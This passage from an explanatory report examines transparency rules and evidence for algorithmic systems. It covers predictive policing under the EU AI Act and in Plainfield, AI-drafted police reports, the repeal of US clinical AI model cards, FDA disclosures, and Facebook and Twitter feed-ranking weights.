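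A program that marks blocks where burglaries are likely is legal as long as it does not profile individuals, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Forum adds that systems outside the ban will be high-risk instead. That seems too broad for crime maps, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses covers tools that assess people or evidence, not places. A PredPol-style map therefore faces neither the ban nor the high-risk duties. That changes if police feed the map into a score for each resident, since place of residence is one of the listed characteristics. But the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated in Oakland does not require individual scores, only a map that directs patrols.

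Detectives who have video of a man near a burgled shop, and phone records that put him there at the time, can legally use a model to help judge whether he was involved. The ban excludes systems that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The exclusion would not protect the force if the model had picked his name out of a database and a detective had then looked him up and agreed, because there would have been no such facts when the model scored him.

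This is stricter than the American "principal basis" test, because an investigator's signature at the end is not enough. The European Commission cites a 2022 ruling on air passenger screening, in which the EU's Court of Justice required human reviewers to check a computer's matches using objective criteria.

Risk scores can be flawed even when the law allows them. The European Commission cited OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending, as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation later found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broken privacy law. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it. That instruction followed an ordinary inspection, not the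 AI Act, and it probably helped the people being scored more than the Act has so far.

The ban also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission never explained where national security ends and police work begins. However, the ban can apply to private companies when they predict crime on behalf of the police or because a law requires them to, as banks do when they screen customers for money laundering.

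### Whether anyone has enforced it

About a year after the ban began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under it. The Forum dates enforcement from August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates it from August 2026. Both dates have some basis, because the Act's rules on fines took effect a year before its rules on market surveillance, which give authorities the power to investigate.

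As of May 2026, member states were still designating the authorities that would investigate. Most governments told the European Commission that they saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had little experience with the bans. A police force may have quietly dropped a tool that scored individuals in early 2025 to avoid trouble, but there is no public count of such tools before and after the ban that would show this.

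### What the high-risk duties would reveal

The Act deals most directly with black-box AI in its duties for high-risk systems. Suppliers of these systems must keep technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see.

| Article | What it requires | Who learns more |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The supplier makes the system clear enough for users to interpret its output, and gives instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | The police force |
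| 14 | The supplier designs the system so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it | The officer overseeing it |
| 26 | The user assigns trained overseers, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | Regulators and, in part, the people scored |
| 27 | A public body assesses the effects on fundamental rights before it uses the system | The regulator |
| 86 | The user explains the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected |

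*Article 26*, in the Commission's online edition, requires a police force to suspend its use of a system and tell the supplier and the regulator if the force has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. It also forbids public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

Article 86 could matter more to someone on a police list. If a force uses a risk score to decide that officers should visit a man regularly, and this significantly affects him, he could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision. He has no such right under the GDPR or the separate directive on police data. But like Amsterdam's contract terms, Article 86 sets no standard for how faithful an explanation has to be.

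He would also have to know that the score existed. The Act generally requires users of a high-risk system to tell people when it helps make decisions about them, but for police it refers to the older directive, which lets countries delay or withhold information to protect investigations. National law can also restrict the right to an explanation. Police entries in the EU database go into a section that the public cannot see, and forces need not pass on sensitive operational data when they report problems. Regulators may therefore understand a police system quite well while the people it scores learn almost nothing about it. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law*, a legal study, warns that such exceptions could seriously weaken the right to a defence.

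### The postponement

The EU changed the timetable in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the official journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the duties for listed uses such as policing would have begun.

| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
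| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

In the recitals, the European Union blames the late arrival of technical standards, official guidance and national authorities. The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent", but a supplier cannot tell from the Act whether listing the ten most important inputs is enough. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without a standard, both the company and the regulator have to guess. The difficulty was real, but the EU's institutions had known about it for some time, and people scored in the meantime bear the consequences.

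Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, formally took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union had postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth. However, the right applies only to decisions from high-risk systems, and the article that classifies listed uses as high-risk is among those postponed. A lawyer could argue that the list itself is enough. The more natural reading is that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so the right does not yet apply to any decisions.

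Systems already on the market get more time to comply. If a company sells a reoffending score to one police force in October 2027, before the deadline, the high-risk duties do not apply to that system until its design changes significantly or August 2030 arrives. The European Union also clarified that this delay covers later copies of the same model. In 2029 a second force could buy the unchanged product and use it for more than a year without the documents, oversight or impact assessment that a new competitor would have to provide.

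The amendments did not change the ban on crime prediction, and they added bans on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. The crime prediction ban, which campaigners had pushed for, is in force, but most of the rules prompted by concern about opacity have not yet taken effect.

### Geolitica in Plainfield

Outside the EU, police use of algorithms has shifted more than it has declined. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023, though no ban required it to. The best public test of its forecasts is The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), which covers Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The reporters found the forecasts on an unsecured server and obtained the city's crime reports through public records requests.

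Each forecast gave a type of crime, one of the company's usual 500-foot boxes and a police shift of just over 11 hours. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that an officer who turns up may prevent the predicted crime and make a good forecast look wrong. This was less of a problem in Plainfield, where officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations. The reporters excluded those visits from the match rates, and including them made no significant difference. They also enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet, which favoured the software.

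| Type of crime | Forecasts | Share matching a reported crime | Crimes reported | Crimes correctly forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,766 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All types forecast | 23,760 | Under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The Markup's conclusion that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map is a little unfair. If robberies and assaults had been spread evenly across the city's six square miles and around the clock, a random box and shift would have matched one about 0.05% of the time. The software did about twelve times better than that, and for burglary it did two or three times better than chance. Forecasts of rare events in small boxes mostly fail even when they contain some information.

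But random boxes are a weak baseline because crime clusters. In Seattle, half of the incidents reported over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Any experienced officer could do better than random boxes, and the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote that her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. A fair test would compare the software's predictions with a map of the previous year's crimes, but The Markup did not do this. Its test also covered only reported crimes in one small city.

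The low match rate is a problem for a police department either way. Plainfield got about 80 forecasts a day, but the most crimes of any type reported there in a day was 22. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he didn't believe officers had used the software often, "if at all". The contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Guarino thought the money might have been better spent on a mentoring programme. Geolitica's website quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino could not explain how the sergeant had reached his conclusions.

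When Geolitica closed, SoundThinking hired its engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. It did not need the code because it had bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. Some customers wanted less forecasting. San Ramon, California, for example, chose Geolitica's cheapest package, which did not include automated predictions. Other customers kept using crime forecasting from a new supplier.

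### When a forecast might help

The evidence against Geolitica does not apply to all forecasting. Newark, also in New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, a method developed at Rutgers University. The software compares crime records with a map of features such as bars, bus stops and vacant lots, and estimates how much each feature raises the risk nearby. Residents can understand the results because the reasons given are identifiable places. Many aggravated assaults in Newark were happening in vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the data to choose which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces, according to The Markup.

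This seems a better use of a forecast than sending a patrol car. If the model is wrong, the neighbourhood still gets a park, whereas a patrol sent to the wrong place can lead to a stop or a fight. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by two of Geolitica's founders, made a similar point when he told The Markup that predicting crime where it doesn't occur is "a destructive issue". The Newark example doesn't show how much crime fell, or whether the new buildings and parks caused any fall.

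A randomised trial in Philadelphia gives stronger evidence. Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues used HunchLab's forecasts and randomly assigned police districts to different kinds of patrol. In their results, published in 2021, property crime was about 31% lower than expected where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas. Unmarked cars had no clear benefit. The 31% reduction was not statistically significant because the predicted areas were small and had few crimes, and the researchers doubted that the effect was big enough to change crime across a district. Still, a department that ran such a trial before buying the software would know far more than Los Angeles or Plainfield did, and it could publish the results.

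### Growth in Britain and at the US border

Britain left the EU before the AI Act, and its police have kept forecasting crime. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK reported that 32 British forces had used systems that predict where crime will happen and 11 had used systems that predict who will be involved. These figures include tools that forces have since dropped, such as Durham's HART, so they don't show whether use has grown. But the government plans to expand police use of AI. In August 2025 it announced funding for a national map, due by 2030, to predict where crime will occur, and in January 2026 it promised a national centre to develop AI tools and spread them among police forces.

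Risk scores for individuals have not disappeared either. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a UK Ministry of Justice project to predict who might commit murder, using data that included police records. The ministry said the work was only research. Amnesty and other groups want Parliament to ban predictive policing, and in 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban as an amendment to a policing bill. The House of Commons passed the bill without it.

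In the United States, the clearest growth is in a little-known federal programme. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the Border Patrol was using cameras to read number plates across the country, and that an algorithm flagged vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then ask local police to stop the driver. The officer would often give another reason for the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. The programme began near the border about a decade earlier and had expanded over the previous five years. The Border Patrol's parent agency said that strict policies and constitutional protections governed its use of plate readers.

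This is a nearly pure case of opacity through secrecy. According to the Associated Press, the Border Patrol had tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details. A driver who believes he was stopped for speeding has no reason to ask about an algorithm. In the EU, a police system that predicted crime from travel patterns alone would probably fall under the ban, because the legal definition of profiling includes a person's movements. A government might argue, however, that the system served national security.

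### Reports drafted by a language model

The newest police tools help write reports instead of predicting crime. In April 2024 the American company Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, released Draft One. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in gaps, corrects the text and signs it. Axon markets Draft One as a way to save time, but a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, by Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistance did not make officers write reports any faster.

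A mistake in an AI-drafted police report can do as much harm as a bad risk score, because prosecutors rely on the report when they decide on charges, and officers reread it before they testify. If a draft says a suspect reached for his waistband, but nobody on the recording mentions this and the officer signs without noticing, a defence lawyer will want to know whether the detail came from the officer's memory or from the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could compare it with the signed version. An Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice that spared customers disclosure problems. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, had already told police that it would not accept reports written with AI.

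Two states responded with laws in 2025. In Utah, a report that contains AI-generated text must disclose this, and the officer must certify that he or she has checked it. California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. Neither state requires anyone to explain how the language model chose its words, but California's law lets a lawyer compare the draft, the final report and the recording, which is a practical remedy when nobody can interpret the model.

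## Disclosure rules for clinical AI and their repeal, 2022 to 2026

Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model had no general right to see how the company had tested it. In December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US federal agency that certifies medical record software, released a rule known as HTI-1 to change that. From 1 January 2025, makers of certified software had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. The list became known as a model card. In October 2026, ONC repealed the requirement, effective 28 December.

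HTI-1 came closer than any other American rule to what the early critics wanted for medicine, because it addressed both secrecy and missing records. ONC (2024) listed better "algorithm transparency" among the rule's benefits. Later hospital studies probably influenced the rule more than the warnings of 2015 to 2017 did. The card had fields for outside testing, which many hospitals had never seen for Epic's model, and for fairness, on which the care-management algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues had failed.

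### What went on a card

Certification is voluntary, but few makers of record software can do without it. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

The rule covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition applied regardless of the tool's risk. It also applied regardless of complexity, so a simple regression needed a card just as a neural network did.

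The 31 attributes fall into nine categories. The table gives the number in each, with entries for an invented sepsis alert.

| Category | Attributes | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Made and paid for by the record-software company; predicts the risk of sepsis in the next six hours, from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | 4 | Helps ward doctors and nurses decide which adult inpatients to examine; does not replace their judgement |
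| Cautions | 2 | Do not use for children; gives many false alarms in cancer patients |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Trained on 300,000 stays at two city teaching hospitals; uses age and sex but not race; 12% of patients were black; no rural hospitals |
| Fairness process | 2 | Company compared missed cases by race and sex, then retrained the model |
| External validation | 4 | Not available |
| Performance | 5 | AUC of 0.82 at the training hospitals; catches 70% of cases in white patients and 64% in black patients; no outside results; no studies of deaths or length of stay |
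| Monitoring | 4 | Company checks accuracy and fairness once a year; no local results |
| Updates | 2 | New version every two years; company corrects known problems within 90 days |

A rural hospital would learn from this card that the company trained the alert on patients unlike the hospital's own, and that nobody has tested it anywhere else. The hospital could ask for a trial on its own records before switching the alert on, or refuse to buy it.

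A buyer could also ignore the card. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy and accepted "not available" as an answer for external validation. It required only disclosure, the weakest form of constraint. The card didn't have to include the reason an alert had gone off for a particular patient, so the rule did not address the model's complexity. Companies also didn't have to state explicitly how they had defined sepsis in their training data, though that definition was one of the main problems with Epic's first model. A buyer would have to spot it in the description of the output.

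Software makers could put the card on the screen or behind a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024). They also had to assess and reduce the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did it.

### Tools made by other companies

If a hospital kept its records in Epic's software but bought its sepsis alert from a start-up, Epic had to provide fields where the hospital could enter the 31 facts about the alert. Neither Epic nor the start-up had to fill them in, unless Epic supplied the alert as part of its own product. The hospital could demand the information from the start-up only under its contract.

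ONC had proposed that record software should at least tell users when another company's attributes were missing. It dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. ONC certified record software but had no similar power over a start-up that never applied for certification, so HTI-1 covered Epic's sepsis model well and could miss a rival alert running on the same ward.

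### Why ONC repealed the cards

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory rule, and took comments until the end of February. It released the final rule on 26 October 2026. The rule cuts 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven, including the one on decision support. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that software makers no longer have to build or update the cards. Certification audits will also stop covering how software makers watch for drift, a decline in a model's accuracy as patients or medical practice change.

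The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. GAO's review of the rule's procedure, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) dates the end of the card requirement to 28 December, so it will have lasted just under two years.

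ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. This is plausible, since a nurse with a patient who may have sepsis has no time to read about the demographics of a training set. But some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the staff who choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software also read the cards. Counting how often clinicians open the cards during care would miss a committee that reads them before a purchase, even if the hospital's 2,000 clinicians never do.

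In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sought similar information in a letter to the heads of 30 hospitals. He asked which decision-making software they used and how they checked it for racial bias. A hospital with a complete card for each tool could answer much of the letter quickly.

The second reason was cost. ONC put the savings from HTI-5 at $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion if they continue forever and each future year counts for 7% less than the one before. These figures cover all 21 criteria that the rule removed or revised, most of which are unrelated to AI, so they greatly overstate the cost of the cards. ONC also argued that the cards discouraged investment. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says more broadly that fewer requirements will bring new competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice.

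ONC also said the requirement affected a fairly small group of software makers, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). This was true, and a company that had to write cards could fairly complain that its start-up rivals did not. The same fact could equally have supported extending the requirement to start-ups, though that would probably have needed a new law.

Finally, ONC said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But those two mostly do not make up for the repealed requirements.

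A large majority of the people who commented on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC had also proposed to drop all 13 of its privacy and security criteria, but it gave way on those after most commenters objected. One argument was that small and rural hospitals have too little bargaining power to get such protections written into a contract. They would have the same trouble getting a contract to require the facts on a model card. Gayed defends the different treatment by saying that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas how a vendor should explain its AI can be left to the market. But a small hospital can't easily verify what data a company used to train its model, either.

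The administration's general policy seems to have influenced the proposed repeal more than any evidence about the cards did. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal cited both the White House's deregulatory approach to AI and a lack of proven clinical usefulness. ONC proposed the repeal less than a year after the cards became compulsory, leaving little time to learn whether they were useful. Hospitals had no reason to announce that they had turned down a tool because of its card, and the rule did not require anyone to count such cases.

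### What the FDA still asks for

In September 2022 the FDA published final guidance on the Cures Act exemption, which covers decision support software whose advice doctors can check. The guidance was stricter than the industry had hoped. The agency said that a risk score for a specific disease, or an alert that calls for urgent action, generally makes a product a medical device. On that reading, a sepsis alert needs FDA authorisation. In April 2024 the agency authorised one, Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis.

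The guidance recommended that developers who wanted their software to stay exempt give a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how well it did in clinical testing. This overlaps a good deal with the model card. But ONC's certifiers examined whether software could show the card's attributes, whereas a company that considers its product exempt usually makes that judgement itself and never sends the FDA an application.

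The FDA then loosened its approach in January 2026. Under its revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option makes clinical sense and the product meets the other criteria. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the advice. Nine months later, ONC cited the FDA's role as a reason to drop the cards, although the FDA had decided to review less.

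### How much the FDA's public summaries disclose

The FDA had authorised about 1,250 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, and the total has kept rising. Most are for radiology. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route often does not require a new clinical trial.

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public documents for 903 of these devices. They found clinical performance studies for 505, or 56%. The documents for another 24% stated that nobody had done one. Only 12 devices, about 1.3%, had evidence from a randomised trial, but a diagnostic tool doesn't always need one. The IDx-DR study wasn't randomised, and it gave a good estimate of how often the software was right. Randomised trials matter more for finding out whether patients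 do better when doctors use a tool.

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, John Lin and colleagues reviewed the FDA's summaries for 691 devices. The summaries omitted the study design for 47% of the devices, the size of the training sample for 53% and demographic information for 96%. Another 2025 study, in *npj Digital Medicine*, scored 1,012 summaries on 17 features, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy of the model. The average score was 3.3.

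These numbers measure public disclosure, not testing. A company may have given the FDA detailed results that never appeared in the summary. But a hospital can read only the summary, and it will usually find less there than on the card ONC has abolished. The EU's AI Act won't help soon, because its duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028.

### The nondiscrimination rule and hospital contracts

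In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a federal nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding, rather than to software companies. The rule covers decision-support tools ranging from paper flowcharts to neural networks. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

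The rule's focus on inputs is a weakness, because the biased care-management algorithm did not use race as an input. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but a hospital searching its software for race variables would not find the tool.

When the department judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination. The card was a convenient way to pass on that information. Once it is gone, a hospital that wants to comply has to ask the developer, and one that prefers not to know has a slightly better excuse. The rule also does not cover accuracy, so it does not address a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases in every racial group, even though such an alert may be useless.

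That leaves hospitals to write their own terms. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the 31 attributes in every purchase agreement and again with each update, do their own monitoring of the tools, and record which alerts staff override. Amsterdam's contract terms show that a public buyer can also require audits, and a large hospital group could probably do the same. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, offers a voluntary model card that hospitals can ask vendors to complete.

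Many hospitals don't yet do the checks this would require. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, most often from the company that supplied their record software. Of these hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to have done so. In June 2026, officials said that healthcare organisations had asked the department for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Four months later, the department removed one of the few sources of evidence those organisations had.

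Doctors have a direct interest in this because they may be sued when a tool fails. In November 2026, the American Medical Association published a brief that gives physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities for clinical AI. The association argues that each should be accountable for its own part, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief has no legal force, but a hospital could use it in negotiations with a vendor.

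### Medicare's AI reviewers

Insurers also use AI to decide which treatments to pay for, and several states have limited this. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must also use the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups. A 2025 Texas law bars companies that review claims from using an automated system to make all or part of such a denial. A similar Arizona law took effect in July 2026.

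These laws don't govern traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in Texas, Arizona and four other states. Doctors there seek approval before providing certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. A clinician has to confirm any refusal, but part of the companies' pay comes from the money that refusals save.

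The public knows how the pilot went mainly because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the records. The foundation released a second set in October 2026, the day after ONC finalised HTI-5. According to Nonalgorithmic, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. The administrators announced neither the demands nor the problems, which included late decisions, refusals that seemed to be wrong and an online portal that wasn't ready when the pilot began.

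The records also show that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests the software had held back.

This shows that patients would have lost a great deal if the software's first answer had been final. It doesn't prove that the software was wrong 58% of the time, since a high reversal rate would be expected if its makers designed it to approve only the obvious cases and leave the others to people. Approval rates also can't be used to judge whether clinicians were right to refuse the remaining 16.

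The model card under HTI-1 contained a company's description of its own product, written before anyone used it. The WISeR records instead came from an agency that checked how companies performed in practice. An agency can keep such records to itself, and it took a lawsuit to get these released.

### Do explanations protect patients?

Early warnings about black-box AI in medicine were based on the assumption that doctors would make better decisions if they could see a model's reasons. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam challenged this assumption in *The Lancet Digital Health*, criticizing after-the-fact explanations of complex models.

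For medical images, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the result. Suppose a model reports pneumonia and the map highlights the lower right lung. A doctor may assume that the model based the result on the cloudy patch there. But the same area contains blood vessels and the edge of the heart, and the map doesn't show which of these mattered. The doctor is likely to fill in a sensible reason, whether or not the model used it. Ghassemi and her colleagues concluded that thorough testing protects patients better than explanations of individual results.

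Their argument supports disclosing most of what was on the model card, though it is sometimes treated as a case against transparency. Someone deciding whether to trust a model based on its test results needs to know who tested it, on which patients and how well it did.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment on the question in *JAMA* in December 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of acute breathing failure in invented patients. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have more than one. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which participants would also see heat maps,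 which for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis.

| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference small enough to be chance, even though they pointed to the wrong places and so should have exposed the biased model. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might help. The participants also took part through an online survey, where they could not examine a patient or consult a colleague.

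Later experiments found much the same with other specialists. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the relevant area marked on the image were correct about 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw a more general explanation. When the advice was wrong, both groups were correct only about a quarter of the time. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues tested 116 dermatologists on melanoma that year and found that explanations raised their confidence and trust in the AI but did not make them significantly more accurate than AI advice alone did.

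Language models produce explanations in fluent prose, which may be harder to doubt than a heat map. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors diagnosed written cases with ChatGPT's help after completing 20 hours of training in AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored about 73%, against 85% for those given sound advice.

This evidence weakens the case for the Cures Act exemption, which relies on doctors to catch mistakes. It does less to weaken the case for readable models, because the researchers who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia project had time to ask why it looked odd. Jabbour's participants saw only a few coloured patches while trying to diagnose a patient, and could not inspect the rest of the model.

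## News ranking: from company promises to legal audits, 2016 to 2026

Outsiders had little way to test Facebook's news feed in 2016, unlike hospitals, which can test clinical software on their own patients. For several years, the public learned about ranking mainly from what companies chose to publish and employees leaked. Since 2023 the European Union has required the largest platforms to assess their recommender systems, pay for yearly audits and offer users an alternative.

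### How a feed puts posts in order

Most large feeds work in roughly the same way.

1. The software gathers candidate posts from friends, groups and pages the user follows, and often from strangers.
2. Learned models predict how likely this user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, commenting on it or hiding it.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
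4. It sorts the posts by score and applies extra rules, for example to avoid showing several posts in a row from one person.

The probabilities in this example are invented. Facebook used the weights in the last column, according to a 2021 investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment.

| Post | Like | Reaction | Comment | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 1, 5 and 30 |
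|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| A newspaper report on the city budget | 18% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.195 | 0.38 |
| A group member's attack on the mayor | 5% | 6% | 4% | 0.15 | 1.55 |

With equal weights, the attack on the mayor comes last. With Facebook's weights, it scores 0.05 + (5 × 0.06) + (30 × 0.04) = 1.55 and comes first. The user's tastes and the models' predictions are the same in both cases.

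The weights would fit on an index card, so they are opaque only if the company keeps them secret. The predictions are harder to explain, because they come from models with millions of parameters. But someone who knew only the weights would know a lot about what the company was trying to get users to do.

### Facebook's change of weights

Facebook introduced those weights as part of a change Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018. The feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and relatives, over posts from businesses and news outlets. Zuckerberg expected news to fall from about 5% of the feed to about 4%. He cited research suggesting that talking to people online was better for well-being than passively reading or watching.

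The announcement followed more than a year of criticism over false news, but the company had a good reason to reward comments even without that pressure. The internal documents behind the *Journal*'s investigation show that comments, likes and shares had been falling during 2017, and that staff worried people might eventually stop using the site.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied the documents before she left. They included research in which staff warned that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Political parties in Europe had told Facebook that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people would find ways to exploit any such system and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage.

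That team had some success. According to *The Washington Post*'s reporting on the same documents, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity on the site did not fall. In the example above, though, the cut would not change the order. Even if every reaction to the attack on the mayor were angry, its score would drop only to 1.25, because most of the score comes from comments.

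Unlike outside critics, the staff who argued for this change could see the weights and test alternatives. The public did not learn of the change until a year later.

### What users could find out

In March 2019 Facebook added a "Why am I seeing this post?" button. A user who clicked it might read that she was seeing a post because she followed a page and often commented on its posts. She also got shortcuts for seeing more or less of that page. She could see some of the reasons but not how much weight each carried, so she could not have learned that the company valued one of her comments as much as 30 likes. In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, published 22 "system cards" describing how it ranked different parts of Facebook and Instagram. The cards listed many of the signals it used, again without the weights.

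Companies can also easily withdraw transparency they offer voluntarily. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading. Meta opened the replacement to academics and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms.

Twitter disclosed more than Facebook. In 2021 it published a study by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter researchers, that compared ranked feeds with the feeds of users Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking boosted politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left. Twitter could not explain why, even though its researchers had access to the whole system.

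On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of its ranking code. The system selected about 1,500 candidate posts for each user, and a neural network with about 48 million parameters predicted how the user would react to each. Twitter also published the weights given to these reactions, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then responded to, and −369 for a report to moderators. A 0.1% chance of a report therefore lowered a post's score by 0.369 points, about as much as a 74% chance of a like raised it.

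The release left out the trained parameters, the data, and much of the code for advertising and safety, so nobody outside Twitter could run the system on a real account. New York's source-code bill would have had the same problem. Researchers had been able to study what the algorithm did in practice by using Twitter's data, which was more useful than the code for most purposes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that Twitter was also ending free access to that data.

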